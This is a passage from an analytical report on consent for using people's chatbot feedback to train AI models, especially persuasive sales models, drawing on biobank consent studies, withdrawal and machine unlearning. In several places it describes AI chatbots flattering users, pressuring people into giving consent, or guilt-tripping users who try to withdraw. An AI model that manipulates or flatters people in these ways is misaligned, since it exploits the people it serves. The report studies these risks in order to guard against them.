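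*Consent Form for Use of Tissue For Research*, a template for tissue banks, is for patients about to have a biopsy or surgery to find out whether they have cancer. After an explanation of the research and its risks, the patient circles "Yes" or "No" beside only three statements. Agreeing to the first lets the bank keep her leftover tissue for cancer research, and agreeing to the second lets it keep the tissue for research on other health problems, such as diabetes or Alzheimer's disease. Agreeing to the third lets someone contact her about joining more research. Her answers don't affect her care.

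In *An e-consent framework for tiered informed consent for human genomic research*, Tamuhla, Tiffin and Allie (2022) describe a longer list of eleven separate consents, which they developed in South Africa. For example, a participant in a diabetes study can allow later research on diabetes but not on other conditions, or keep her genetic data out of ancestry studies. Each question comes directly after the information it concerns, and a trained staff member goes through the form with her in person. The software stores every answer, so researchers can quickly find people who have agreed to a particular use.

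*Developing a Simplified Consent Form for Biobanking* argues that tiered consent works best when a biobank collects samples for one condition, because donors can then choose between allowing research on that condition only and allowing research on others as well. For a biobank that serves many kinds of research, a list of possible studies would be burdensome and uninformative. A chatbot company is more like the second kind of biobank, so its consent form should offer a few categories that matter to contributors rather than a list of projects.

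The company also has to be able to keep its promises. Mendy, Caboux and Lawlor (2017), in *Common Minimum Technical Standards and Protocols for Biobanks Dedicated to Cancer Research*, advise biobanks to offer an option only if they can record the answer and act on it. The most common problem is a database that doesn't hold donors' decisions, so staff have to search for the consent form whenever they send out a sample. No company could search for consent forms this way for millions of conversations.

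### How a menu changes people's choices

A large US experiment suggests that a menu has little effect on how many people join. The eMERGE Network, a group of medical centres that combine genetic research with patients' health records, posted a survey to 90,000 people and received 13,000 replies. Each person read one of three descriptions of an imaginary biobank, which the researchers had assigned at random:

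| Consent | Who could use the data |
|---|---|
| Tiered: donors choose which types of medical research to allow | Researchers who apply for access |
| Broad: donors agree to all kinds of medical research | Researchers who apply for access |
| Broad: donors agree to all kinds of medical research | Anyone, through a public online database |

Of the respondents, 66% were willing to take part, and willingness did not differ between the three versions. The researchers showed each person only one version because people who compare several tend to favour the most restrictive, and a real biobank normally offers only one. The response rate was only 15.8%, and nobody was giving up any data. The survey measured willingness to join, so the results, which the network published in 2017, don't show which purposes people would have refused on the tiered form.

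Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston studied people who were joining real genetic studies. They began with focus groups drawn from 15 people in an epilepsy study. According to *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* (D'Abramo, Schildmann and Vollmann, 2015), these participants preferred several options for sharing their data, but were more likely to agree to public release when they had fewer options.

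*To share or not to share* (2011) describes a randomised trial that the Baylor researchers then ran with 323 people. One consent form offered only public release of the participant's genetic data. A second let participants choose between public release and no release, and a third added the option of release to a restricted database. At first, 83.9% of participants accepted public release. The researchers later explained all the options to everyone and let them choose again. This time 53.1% chose public release, 33.1% the restricted database and 13.7% no release. Only one person refused to join a genetic study because of concerns about data sharing.

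The first figure combines all three forms, including the one without an alternative, and the second comes after people were given both a detailed explanation and a wider choice. So the trial doesn't isolate the effect of adding an option. But it shows that many people who accept the widest use would choose a narrower one if they could. An AI company with a single "improve the model" switch may likewise be wrong to count everyone who leaves it on as willing.

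People can also forget what they chose. D'Abramo and colleagues describe later interviews with 229 participants. More than a quarter didn't remember signing a consent form, and 54% couldn't correctly identify whom they had agreed to share their data with.

In *Patient Perspectives About Decisions to Share Medical Data and Biospecimens for Research*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2019) gave 1,246 patients at two Californian medical centres a menu to choose which parts of their records and samples researchers could use. The centres honoured their choices during the study. About 73% shared selectively, 23% shared everything with everyone, and 4% shared nothing. While 3.7% refused to share with researchers at their own medical centre, 28.3% refused to share with other non-profit institutions and 47.4% with for-profit ones.

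The researchers also varied the form at random. Some patients had to select what they wanted to share, while others started with everything selected and had to remove items. Patients shared each of the menu's 59 items more often when everything was already selected. Splitting the menu into 59 items instead of 18 categories had much less effect. For a company that wants to know what contributors really accept, the default selection therefore matters more than a moderate difference in the menu's length.

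Some people prefer broad consent to separate permissions. *Public's attitudes on participation in a biobank for research* (Porteri, Pasqualetti and colleagues, 2014) reports that 57% of patients' relatives surveyed at an Italian clinic preferred broad consent and 12% preferred a multi-layered form. But people's willingness to share can depend heavily on the use. In *Context matters in genomic data sharing*, 90% of Australian respondents would share genetic data in a scenario about diagnosing an adult, compared with only 30% in one about a direct-to-consumer test.

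### Labels that travel with the data

A contributor's choices have no effect if the team that trains the model never sees them. Genetic researchers had a similar problem, because committees had to interpret many differently worded consent forms whenever someone requested data. *Future-proofing genomic data and consent management* (Oliva, Kaphle et al., 2024) points out that this manual review doesn't scale easily.

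The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international body that sets standards for sharing genetic data, approved a partial solution in 2019. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili and colleagues, 2021) describes this solution, a set of 25 labels that people and software can read. Permission labels specify the kind of research a dataset may be used for, such as any research, any health research, or research on one disease. Modifiers narrow the permission, for example to non-profit use.

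Researchers write the consent form using terms that match the labels, then attach the labels to the dataset. Another researcher, who wants to study melanoma, then searches for data she may use. Because the labels form a hierarchy, she finds datasets labeled for melanoma research, for all health research, or for any research. When she requests access, she describes her project in the same terms, and a committee or a program compares her request with the dataset's labels. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* describes software designed to reproduce the committee's decision by making this comparison.

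In one evaluation, the labels could represent about 96% of the consent terms in the datasets examined. By 2021 they were in use on more than 200,000 datasets, but 203,900 of these came from a Japanese network that counts each sample as a dataset. All the other institutions together accounted for about 2,500.

The same approach could work for feedback data, with some changes. Biobanks usually label a whole dataset, but users of the same chatbot may make different choices. *'CTRL'* describes an Australian platform that labels each person's data separately. A chatbot company would similarly need to attach each contributor's choices to all of their conversations and ratings.

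The company would also have to extend the labels to reward models. Suppose 50,000 contributors allow training for accuracy, and 5,000 of them also allow training for sales. A reward model trained on feedback from all 50,000 should carry a label for accuracy only. To build one for sales, the company would have to train a new model using only feedback from the 5,000. Without this rule, the company could respect every label on the conversations and still use the reward model for any purpose.

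In a hierarchy of permissions, a company could classify sales training as a kind of general product training, and permission for the general category would then automatically include sales training. Persuasion training therefore needs a separate category that no general permission covers.

Labels also need precise definitions. Lawson and colleagues report that some committees took a ban on "commercial use" to exclude companies, while others took it to exclude commercial purposes, whoever pursued them. A contributor's refusal of "commercial persuasion" could be misunderstood in the same way, so her label should record separately what the data may be used to train and which organisations may use it.

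The meaning of each Data Use Ontology label is permanent. A similar rule for feedback data would prevent a company from collecting conversations for "quality" and later redefining the word to include sales. But precise labels can't make up for consent that was vague when it was given. If a company collected conversations "to improve our services" and later labelled them "persuasion allowed", it would be presenting its own interpretation as the contributors' choice. Getting several companies to honour the same labels is another problem.

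### A menu for feedback data

The menu below is a proposal that applies the biobank approach to feedback data. No biobank study shows how contributors would respond to it.

| Purpose | Example | Starting position |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and quality | Correcting false or unclear answers | On, with a clear notice and an easy way to refuse |
| Safety testing | Measuring whether a model flatters or manipulates people | On, with a clear notice and an easy way to refuse |
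| General product training | Training the company's next assistant | Off until the contributor says yes |
| Persuasive models kept inside controlled research | Building a persuasive model to study the danger | Off until the contributor says yes |
| Persuasion for advertising, sales, politics or retention | Training a sales agent, or an app that keeps people talking | Off, with a separate yes for each of the four |

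People who rate an answer generally expect the company to use the rating to correct mistakes. They are less likely to expect its use in safety testing, but this only measures a model's behaviour, and many contributors would benefit from it. A clear notice and a working opt-out seem enough for both uses. Safety testing includes measuring how persuasive an existing model is, but not training a model to be more persuasive, even to study the danger.

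Controlled research needs opt-in consent because contributors would not normally expect their feedback to be used this way and may object on principle. The permission should cover only models that stay with the research team, and the research should undergo the kind of review that broad consent requires.

The case for requiring an active yes is strongest for the last row, because these uses may turn contributors' own words against people like them, and Kim and colleagues showed that the default changes what people share. Each of the four purposes should also have its own permission, since someone who doesn't mind advertising may firmly oppose political persuasion. To keep the menu short, the company could show these four questions only to people who want to consider them and treat no answer as a refusal.

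Even permission to use feedback for sales wouldn't cover training an agent that the company plans to reward for selling people insurance they don't need, because the word "sales" doesn't convey that plan.

General product training is the hardest purpose to set a default for. Companies will object that they would lose a lot of data if they had to ask first, and they are probably right, because most people leave settings alone. But this is also the vaguest of the purposes, almost as open-ended as an "improve our services" clause, so it is risky to infer agreement from silence.

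### Who agrees to the persuasion tier

A menu lets sceptical people contribute to accuracy without helping to build a persuader. The drawback is that the people who do allow persuasion training may differ from everyone else. In an invented example, a company has 10,000 contributors, of whom half trust AI companies and half do not. The persuasion tier is acceptable to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second:

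| Group | Contributors | Allow persuasion training | Share of the resulting pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI companies | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
| Do not trust them | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% |

The company began with equal numbers of trusting and sceptical contributors, but now has four trusting contributors for every sceptic. A model trained on this pool learns mostly from people unlike the sceptics it will later be used to persuade.

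This can change which replies the reward model prefers. Suppose that reply A moves trusting people by 6 points and sceptics by 0, while reply B moves both groups by 4. Among all 10,000 contributors, B would do better, with an average of 4 points against 3 for A. In the pool, the averages are

A: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8

B: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 4

A reward model that can't distinguish between the two groups would select A, which has no effect on sceptics. A research institute using that reward model could then underestimate how persuasive a model might be to sceptics.

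The institute could correct the proportions by counting each sceptic's conversation four times. But this works only if the 1,000 sceptics who agreed respond like the 4,000 who refused, and they may not, since they were willing to take part. Paying people to join a separate study might bring in more sceptics, though it would still miss those who would refuse any payment.

The example's percentages are made up, but the pattern is realistic. *Studying the impact of translational genomic research* reports that respondents to the eMERGE survey were more reluctant to take part if they had less trust in healthcare and researchers or worried more about privacy. Black respondents and those with less education or lower incomes were also more reluctant. A persuasion pool could therefore underrepresent some social groups as well as people with particular opinions about AI.

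The UK experiments suggest that much of what persuades one person also persuades others, so sceptics shouldn't assume they are protected just because the model has learned little about them.

### When training for quality increases persuasion

A contributor can allow training for accuracy, refuse all training for persuasion, and still help make a model more persuasive. People who rate answers for quality may well favor fuller replies, which also tend to be more persuasive, and GPT-4o's general training seems to have made it more persuasive as a side effect. If this happens often, contributors have less control than the separate permissions imply.

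Developers could define each tier by what the training rewards. In the road-charge example, training on the label "the user liked this answer" would fall under the quality tier, and training on "the user changed their mind" would fall under the persuasion tier. The developer knows which label it will use, so it can check the contributors' permissions beforehand. An auditor could later check the training records.

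This definition does not address the side effect. It also gives companies an incentive to reward persuasion under another name. A company could train its assistant on "problems resolved", for example, and count a problem as resolved when a customer who wanted to cancel a subscription decides to keep it. To prevent this, the persuasion tier would have to cover any measure that records a purchase, a vote, a gift, a change of opinion or time spent in an app, if the company uses that measure to train, filter or choose between models.

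A rule this broad would sometimes cover legitimate work. A tutor that corrects a pupil's mistake about fractions, for example, also changes what she believes. The developer could keep tutoring in the quality tier by rewarding the pupil's correct answers on a later test rather than her agreement, but most political questions have no such test.

The other answer is to define the tier by what the finished model can do. The developer would randomly assign people to talk to the old or new version and measure how far their opinions moved. If the new version was more persuasive by at least an agreed amount, the developer would need permission for persuasion from everyone whose data it had used. This test would catch accidental increases in persuasiveness as well as deliberate ones that the developer had disguised.

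Such tests are expensive. As a rule of thumb, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups needs about

people per group = 16 × (spread of the ratings ÷ difference)²

where the spread is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. If it is 25 points, detecting a difference of 3.5 points takes about 820 people in each group, and detecting 1 point takes 10,000. Adjusting for people's initial opinions would reduce these numbers, but the developer would have to repeat the test for different topics and instructions.

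The test result also comes too late, after the developer has trained the model on the data, and removing one contributor's influence from a trained model is difficult. The test would not show whose data made the model more persuasive. To find out, the developer would have to train and test further versions without particular groups of data.

Choosing the limit is also difficult. Ordinary models already shift opinions by several points when instructed to, so a low fixed limit would put almost every capable assistant in the persuasion tier. Anyone who refused consent for that tier would then be unable to contribute to accuracy either. A limit on the increase since the last version avoids this, but a series of small increases could add up to a large one. Both kinds of limit might also penalise a developer whose model became more persuasive because its answers became more accurate.

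Consent is better based on what the training rewards than on capability tests, because the developer and the contributor can both know what will be rewarded beforehand. Capability tests are more useful before release, when the developer can still reduce an unexpected increase in persuasion or restrict the model's use. A contributor to the quality tier would have to accept some risk that the training makes the model more persuasive as a side effect, and the menu should warn her about it.

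Under either definition, a business can still instruct a general assistant to sell, even if the developer trained it only for quality. Extending each contributor's refusal to every later use of the model would stop this, but then one person's refusal could bar all the assistant's customers from using it for sales. In a workable consent menu, the developer can therefore promise only that it won't use a contributor's feedback to train or select models for persuasion.

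## Dynamic consent and withdrawal after training

A consent menu records what contributors want when they fill it in. The company may later think of a new use for their feedback, and contributors may change their minds. Dynamic consent addresses both problems by keeping the company and its contributors in contact. It is most useful before training, because a company can delete a conversation quickly but can't easily remove what a model has learned from it.

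### How dynamic consent works

*Dynamic consent*, by Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014), is the best-known description of dynamic consent and grew out of a project with three Oxford biobanks. Each donor has a personal web page where she can accept a broad range of research, ask the biobank to approach her about each study, or set different rules for different kinds of study. The page also shows how researchers have used her samples, and lets her choose how often the biobank contacts her and whether by letter, email or text message.

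A donor receives a new request when her settings require one or when a study falls outside what she originally agreed to. Her answers are attached to her data as machine-readable labels when it is shared with other institutions. She can also withdraw from one kind of research she objects to and stay in the rest. Kaye and colleagues expect this to keep some donors who would otherwise leave altogether.

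Under meta-consent, people decide in advance how they want to be asked for consent. Ploug and Holm (2017), in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, tested the idea with a phone app for Danish adults. For each kind of health data and research, people could choose to be asked about every project, consent to broad categories, allow everything or refuse completely. Of the 221 people who finished, 62% wanted to be asked every time about private commercial research, compared with 30% for public research. Only 4% refused commercial research outright, so many people seem to prefer having a say in commercial projects to banning them. But only 22% of the people invited finished, and none of them went on to receive the requests they had chosen.

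In *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI*, Barnes, Aboy and colleagues (2024) propose sending donors fewer requests. Under their "demonstrated consent", a donor first talks to a human researcher and gives consent that is broad unless she narrows it. The biobank then keeps a record of every planned and past use of her sample. She can open the record at any time, ask a chatbot to explain it, and change or withdraw her consent. They would store the record on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. They have no working prototype, though some of them are trying to build one.

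The record would suit feedback data well because a company could use it to show a contributor which training runs used her conversations, what each run rewarded, and which products use the resulting models. An ordinary database would be enough, without a blockchain, if outside auditors could check it. But a contributor who never opens the record would have no more control than under broad consent.

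### Few people change their choices

Many people don't sign up for dynamic consent systems when they are optional. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of CTRL*, offered the Australian consent platform to people in a study of inherited heart conditions. Only 15.5% of those invited when they joined the study signed up, and only 11.8% of those invited later by email did. Of the 91 people who registered, 82% allowed universities to use their data, but only 45% allowed companies to.

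Most participants logged in only once, and nobody came back to change an answer. About 64% had asked to be notified whenever researchers received their information. The team sent these notices to 50 people, none of whom logged in afterwards. Haas and colleagues conclude that there was no consent fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after too many requests. This was a weak test, because nobody received more than two notices.

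Take-up is much higher when people use the system to join a study. In *CHRIS*, a health study in northern Italy, all 13,393 participants made their choices on a screen at the study centre, where an assistant could help. More than 99% agreed to further contact. But Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022) report in *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* that only 22 people, about one in 600, changed a choice between 2011 and 2018. The researchers believe that dynamic consent helped the study recruit and keep participants, but they had no comparison group.

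Neither study told participants about anything as contentious as training a sales agent on their conversations. The low numbers therefore show that people rarely revisit their choices when research goes roughly as they expected, but not how they would respond to a surprise.

If people are asked for consent again years later, most may never answer. *Re-contacting participants for inclusion in the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP)* describes an attempt to get new consent from 1,833 people who had taken part in lung cancer studies. Of these, 42.3% agreed and only 5.3% refused. The researchers couldn't find 37.0%, and another 13.7% said they would return the form but never did. Counting everyone who didn't refuse as willing would have put consent at almost 95%. Developers seeking consent for persuasion training should therefore treat a missing reply as a refusal.

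Chatbot companies can reach users more easily, at least while those users keep their accounts. But a company that separates feedback from accounts to protect users' privacy, as Anthropic does, may be unable to tell whose consent it needs to renew or whose conversation it should delete. A company could instead replace each name with a random code and keep the key matching codes to names away from the team that trains the models.

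### The case against asking about everything

In *Dynamic consent*, Bruns and Winkler (2024) criticise the most demanding version of dynamic consent, in which researchers ask donors' permission for every study. Its supporters claim that it gives donors more information. Bruns and Winkler reply that a biobank can inform donors about each study without asking permission, since anyone who dislikes a study can withdraw.

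Supporters also claim that dynamic consent gives donors more control. Bruns and Winkler imagine a donor, Melvin, who lets one genetic study use his data but rejects another. He may have pressed the wrong button, or preferred the study led by a man because of an unconscious bias. They argue that respect for autonomy doesn't require researchers to act on every such choice. They also doubt that choosing between studies that differ only in small details gives donors any meaningful control.

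The argument about control is weaker when applied to AI companies. Bruns and Winkler think society can reasonably expect people who don't want to contribute to medical research to say so, because the research benefits everyone. A company training a sales agent can't reasonably expect the same, and a contributor who refuses on a whim doesn't wrong the company. Whether feedback is used to correct a model's mistakes or to teach it to sell is also more than a small detail.

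Their argument about information is stronger, and it suggests that a company needn't ask again each time it repeats a use that contributors have accepted. But the argument holds only if contributors can withdraw effectively. A contributor who learns of a training run after it has finished may be too late to withdraw her feedback, so the company has to tell her before the run starts.

### When a company should ask again

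*Beyond the EULA* (Hutton and Henderson, 2017) recommends renewing consent when the purpose of data collection changes or when different organisations will receive the data. The table applies this to feedback data and adds new deployments as a reason to renew consent, because the same reward model can be used by a research institute or a sales company.

| Event | What the company should do |
|---|---|
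| Routine retraining for a purpose the contributor has accepted | Add the run to a record she can look up |
| A new training aim, such as rewarding purchases or changes of mind | Ask before training |
| Another company will receive the conversations or the reward model, for example after a takeover | Ask before the transfer |
| A reward model built for research will choose replies in a fundraising or sales chatbot | Ask before the new deployment |
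| Tests show that training for quality has made a model much more persuasive | Tell contributors, and let them keep their data out of later runs |

A rough estimate shows how much depends on the number of requests. Suppose a woman uses five chatbots, and each company starts 40 training projects a year that would use her conversations. If every project required a separate request, she would get

5 × 40 = 200 requests a year

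At a minute each, that is more than three hours. If each company asked only about the changes in the table, perhaps twice a year, she would get ten requests, which would take ten minutes. She would also have to set her preferences at the start. People in the Danish test used the app for a median of about four and a half minutes, so setting preferences for five companies would take about 22 minutes. First visits to the Australian platform averaged eight to ten minutes, so at that rate it would take 40 minutes or more.

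Software could ask fewer questions by guessing some of the answers. Hutton and Henderson tested this with people deciding which of their Facebook data to share with researchers. Their system asked about individual items until it could tell whether a person's answers matched what most people accept. If so, it stopped asking. For the 27.7% of participants who fitted the pattern, it asked 41.1% fewer questions and was 96.5% accurate. For people who didn't fit, it could go back to asking about each item.

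This might be acceptable for low-risk uses such as correcting errors. It would be a poor way to get permission for political persuasion, because the people who object most are likely to differ from the norm, and a wrong guess would put their data into a model.

### What biobanks can undo

Biobanks have learned to promise only limited withdrawal. Someone who withdraws from a medical trial can stop taking the drug. But Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues (2014) point out in *The evolution of withdrawal* that a biobank can't reverse research it has already supported, so withdrawal can only prevent future use of a participant's samples and data.

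UK Biobank offers participants three ways to withdraw. It can stop contacting them but continue to collect and use their health records. It can stop collecting new information but let researchers use what it already has. Or it can destroy their samples and information. Withdrawal does not change completed studies. Similarly, a Dublin biobank for COVID-19 research asks researchers to destroy unused samples and data after a full withdrawal but lets them keep using the results of completed analyses, according to its *Study protocol for the St James's Hospital, Tallaght University Hospital*.

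Stopping future use is hard when other people hold copies of the data. UK Biobank has moved researchers onto an online platform, and according to its *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP*, the company that runs the platform would begin enforcing withdrawals there from 1 April 2026. Researchers lose access to certain files that include a withdrawn participant's data until they complete an update. But Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* reports that many research groups still hold participants' data from before the platform became compulsory in 2024. UK Biobank (2026) also describes three cases in which people apparently exported participants' data from the platform against its rules, and the data then appeared in listings on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace.

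A trained model can also act as a copy of its training data. UK LLC, a British service that gives researchers secure access to data from long-term population studies, doesn't let them take any AI model out of its secure environment, because the model's weights might contain participants' data. The rule is meant to protect privacy, but it also helps with withdrawal, because the service knows where every model is and could have it deleted or retrained. A company that has published a model's weights can't track every copy or have them all deleted or retrained.

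### Removing a conversation from a model

When a contributor withdraws a conversation, the company can act at several stages. The first two take the least work but don't change any model the company has already trained.

1. **Delete the record.** The company removes the conversation, its labels and any copies held by vendors. This prevents new uses of the conversation.
2. **Leave it out of the next run.** The next model learns nothing directly from the conversation. The current one stays in use until the company replaces it.
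3. **Retrain the reward model.** The company trains it again from a copy that never saw the conversation, using only the remaining data.
4. **Unlearn.** The company tries to remove the conversation's influence from a trained model without repeating all of its training.

The effect of the third stage depends on how the company used the reward model. In the UK persuasion study, the reward model only picked the best of several drafts, so replacing it would remove the withdrawn conversation's influence from the system. If a company has used the reward model to change a chatbot's weights, replacing the reward model won't undo those changes. The company would also have to retrain a copy of the chatbot saved before that training, using the new reward model.

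European data protection law gives people a right to withdraw consent, but *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data* (Phuyal, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) notes that the law doesn't specify what should happen once the data are part of a trained model. A company should therefore tell contributors in advance which stages of withdrawal it will carry out, and how soon.

### Training in separate parts

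Companies can reduce the computation needed for retraining by preparing for withdrawals before training begins. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues divide the training data into parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers. A reward model built this way could average the separate models' scores. If one person withdraws, the company retrains only the model that used her data. They also save copies of each model during training, so retraining can start from the last copy made before her data was used.

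With 20 parts, one withdrawal means retraining a twentieth of the system. The saving shrinks quickly as withdrawals add up. If they fall at random, any given part has a 19 in 20 chance of escaping each one. For 40 withdrawals, the expected number of parts that need retraining is

20 × (1 − (19/20)⁴⁰) ≈ 17.4

A company that handled all 40 together would therefore have to retrain about 17 of the 20 parts, which is nearly as much work as starting again. Yet if the company has 50,000 contributors, those 40 people are fewer than one in a thousand.

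The company also has to keep each person's conversations in the same part. If it scattered one woman's 30 conversations at random across 20 parts, her withdrawal would affect about 16 of them. Using more parts would reduce the work, but each model would then learn from less data. Splitting the 56,283 conversations from the UK study into 20 parts would leave about 2,800 for each model, which may be too few to learn much about what persuades people.

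Retraining without the data is slow but removes the data's direct influence. Faster methods, which adjust the finished model until it behaves as if it had forgotten the data, are much less reliable. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, published in 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. After unlearning, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Storing the weights less precisely, a common way to save memory, raised that figure to 83%, which shows that much of the knowledge was still in the models after unlearning.

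Such tests usually check whether a model can still answer questions about a fact or repeat a passage. One person's contribution to persuasion is harder to test for, because the model learns much the same thing from thousands of other conversations. The model may be just as persuasive after a perfect removal, so a contributor can't tell from its behaviour whether the company kept its promise. An auditor would have to check the training records.

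### When a chatbot asks for consent

An AI company can ask for renewed consent through its chatbot, so the contributor can ask what "persuasion training" means and get an immediate answer. But the company wants her to agree, and its chatbot may be more persuasive than any person it could hire. The chatbot may have learned some of that skill from her earlier feedback.

Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting research consent*, discuss a similar problem in clinical trials, where a drug company might use a language model to pressure people into enrolling. They would allow researchers to use language models to ask for consent, with safeguards, though some critics want an immediate ban. The model would be part of a larger consent system that presents every required fact at least once, and it would take its explanations from documents that an ethics committee could approve in advance.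 Researchers could check transcripts of what the model had told people, and a person would step in if something went wrong. The researchers would remain fully accountable for the consent.

Allen and colleagues think that, as a rule of thumb, a model asking for consent should be as persuasive as a human asking for it. Current chatbots may not meet this standard unless companies restrict them, for example by limiting their responses to human speed and length. Those limits removed AI's lead over elite debaters.

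The company could also compare the chatbot with a plain page of text by randomly assigning people to one or the other. Suppose 30% agree after reading the page and 45% after talking to the chatbot. The chatbot may have pressured people, or it may have explained the request better. To find out which, the company would need to check how well each group understood the request and how many people in each group reversed their decision within a month.

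An AI company should also keep acceptance rates out of training and out of decisions about which version to release. A hospital might not need this rule, but an AI company can train on people's answers to consent requests. If it rewards the chatbot for every "yes", or keeps whichever wording gets the most people to agree, the chatbot gets better at obtaining consent whether or not people understand what they are accepting.

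The safest arrangement is to keep the consent decision out of the conversation with the chatbot. The chatbot can answer questions, but the contributor should accept or refuse on a separate screen with fixed wording and equally prominent buttons. After a refusal, the company shouldn't ask again unless the proposed use changes. Contributors should also be able to withdraw without talking to the chatbot, because a companion app that has learned to say it will be lonely when a user goes to bed might respond the same way when she asks to take back her conversations.

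Transcripts of consent conversations need protection too. When a reluctant contributor ends up agreeing, the transcript records her being persuaded, which is the kind of data a developer needs to train a more persuasive model. The company should keep the transcript as evidence of how it obtained her consent, but never train on it.

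## What contributors should be told

Most people will spend only a few seconds reading a request for consent to persuasion training, so it should include the facts most likely to change a contributor's answer and link to a page with the rest. The list and model notices below are proposed wording based on the earlier argument about material facts. They still need testing on real contributors.

### Six facts to disclose

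| Fact | Vague wording | Clear wording |
|---|---|---|
| What the training rewards | "We use feedback to improve our models." | "We reward the model when a customer buys something." |
| Who will use the model, and on whom | "We may share our technology with partners." | "A phone company will use the model to sell contracts to its customers." |
| Whether the contributor could be a target | Usually nothing | "It may try to sell to you." |
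| Who else receives the data | "Trusted third parties may process your data." | "A contractor will read this conversation without your name." |
| What the contributor can withdraw, and until when | "You can withdraw at any time." | "You can withdraw this conversation until training starts on 1 March." |
| What the company does not know | "AI can make mistakes." | "We have not tested how persuasive the model will be." |

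Above all, contributors should be told what the model will be rewarded for, because the company always knows this and contributors usually can't work it out from the task. The description should make clear whose interests the training serves. For example, "We reward sales" doesn't specify whether sales that customers later cancel still count, and a contributor might agree to one version of the reward but not the other.

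Some universities already disclose much of this. The University of Kentucky publishes sample consent wording for its researchers to adapt when a study uses or trains AI. The samples cover the model's purpose, possible commercial uses, and outside software companies that may keep the data and train on it. One includes a warning that participants may be unable to withdraw their data after training. But no sample covers whom the model will be used on. Contributors may care about that most when the model is a sales agent, though it hardly matters for a model that reads medical scans.

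### What people know and want to know

Many people don't know that chatbot companies train on their conversations. For *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg surveyed 157 US adults, most of whom did well on a quiz about AI. Only 48% thought language models use people's input to train future models, and 22% had no idea what happens to it.

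Each person also read 12 descriptions of imaginary studies that involved talking to a language model. The descriptions varied in topic, anonymity, storage time and several other respects, and people were willing to join 61% of the studies. Anonymity had by far the largest effect. People were also more willing to join if the researchers promised to tell them about later uses of their data than if the researchers would seek no further consent. Overall, being able to opt in or out did not make people significantly more willing to join than being informed alone.

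These results support telling people about reuse, but they don't show that telling them is enough. The descriptions covered only two kinds of training, making the model more accurate and tailoring its replies to the participant, and people found studies with either kind more useful than studies with none. They might feel differently about training a sales agent. People also felt more comfortable with an opt-in than with notice alone when researchers would use identifiable conversations to improve a model's accuracy.

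Developers may be poor judges of what contributors mind. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared the views of 212 members of the public with those of 76 AI academics and industry professionals. Among the public, 90% opposed training on copyrighted material without explicit consent and 4% were in favour, compared with 64% and 31% of the practitioners. The researchers recruited partly through university mailing lists and Reddit, so the percentages may not hold for the wider population, and published works are not the same as feedback. Still, the gap is a good reason to test a notice on contributors as well as company staff.

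When people explain why a model is sycophantic, they rarely connect its behaviour with their own ratings. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users thought the model flattered them because human raters reward agreement. Others thought it was a business decision to keep people talking, and some blamed users for wanting praise or giving contradictory instructions. The researchers estimated from a rough keyword count that only about 0.05% of the discussion attributed sycophancy to training on human feedback. The count will have missed some comments, but a notice to contributors still can't assume that they understand the connection. It should explain that a thumbs-up makes similar answers more common.

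### Three model notices

A user about to click the thumbs-up icon might see this:

> Clicking sends us this whole conversation. We will use it to make answers like this one more common. May we also use it to train our AI sales agent? We reward the agent when customers buy something, whether or not they need it. It may try to sell to you, and we cannot predict how persuasive it will become. A contractor will read the conversation with your name removed. You can withdraw the conversation until training starts on 1 March. After that, we can leave it out of later training, but its effect on this agent will remain.

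Below the notice's text, the company would put two equally prominent buttons, "Answers only" and "Answers and sales". Closing the notice would send no feedback. The main text should tell users that they could become targets of the sales agent, because they are already the company's customers and may well encounter it. A company reluctant to publish the sentence about the reward could change the reward, for example by not counting purchases that customers later cancel.

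The company should show the full 97-word notice once, because people won't read it every time they rate an answer. After that, it should show a single line with the user's current choice and a link to change it.

An annotator deciding whether to accept a task needs different information:

> You will choose the more convincing of two sales messages. We will use your choices to train a chatbot by rewarding it for writing messages like the ones you choose. A phone company will use the chatbot to sell contracts to the public, which may include you. The company will receive your choices but not your name. If you refuse, we will offer you other work at the same pay, and your rating will not go down. You can withdraw your choices at any time before training starts on 1 March, and you will keep your pay. We do not yet know which contracts the chatbot will sell.

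Annotators depend on the pay, so offering them other work matters as much as telling them the facts about the chatbot. If an annotator refuses and the vendor has no other work available, the vendor should pay her for the time she had set aside.

A participant in a persuasion study would read this before the conversation:

> You will discuss a public issue with an AI and answer questions before and after. To keep the results accurate, we will not explain the study's full purpose until the end. Then we will tell you what we held back and ask whether we may keep your answers. We may also ask to use your conversation to train an AI model. We will first explain what the model is for, who will use it and on whom. We will not train on your conversation before you decide. You will receive full pay whatever you choose.

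This notice postpones most of the six facts because they would reveal that the AI is trying to persuade the participant. Researchers can wait because they will speak to her again before the study ends. A chatbot company may never get a user's attention again, so it has to tell her all six facts at once.

### Whether knowing helps people resist

A contributor who knows that her feedback trains a sales agent might be harder to persuade when she talks to one. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers warned people about the chatbot they were using, and the results are mixed.

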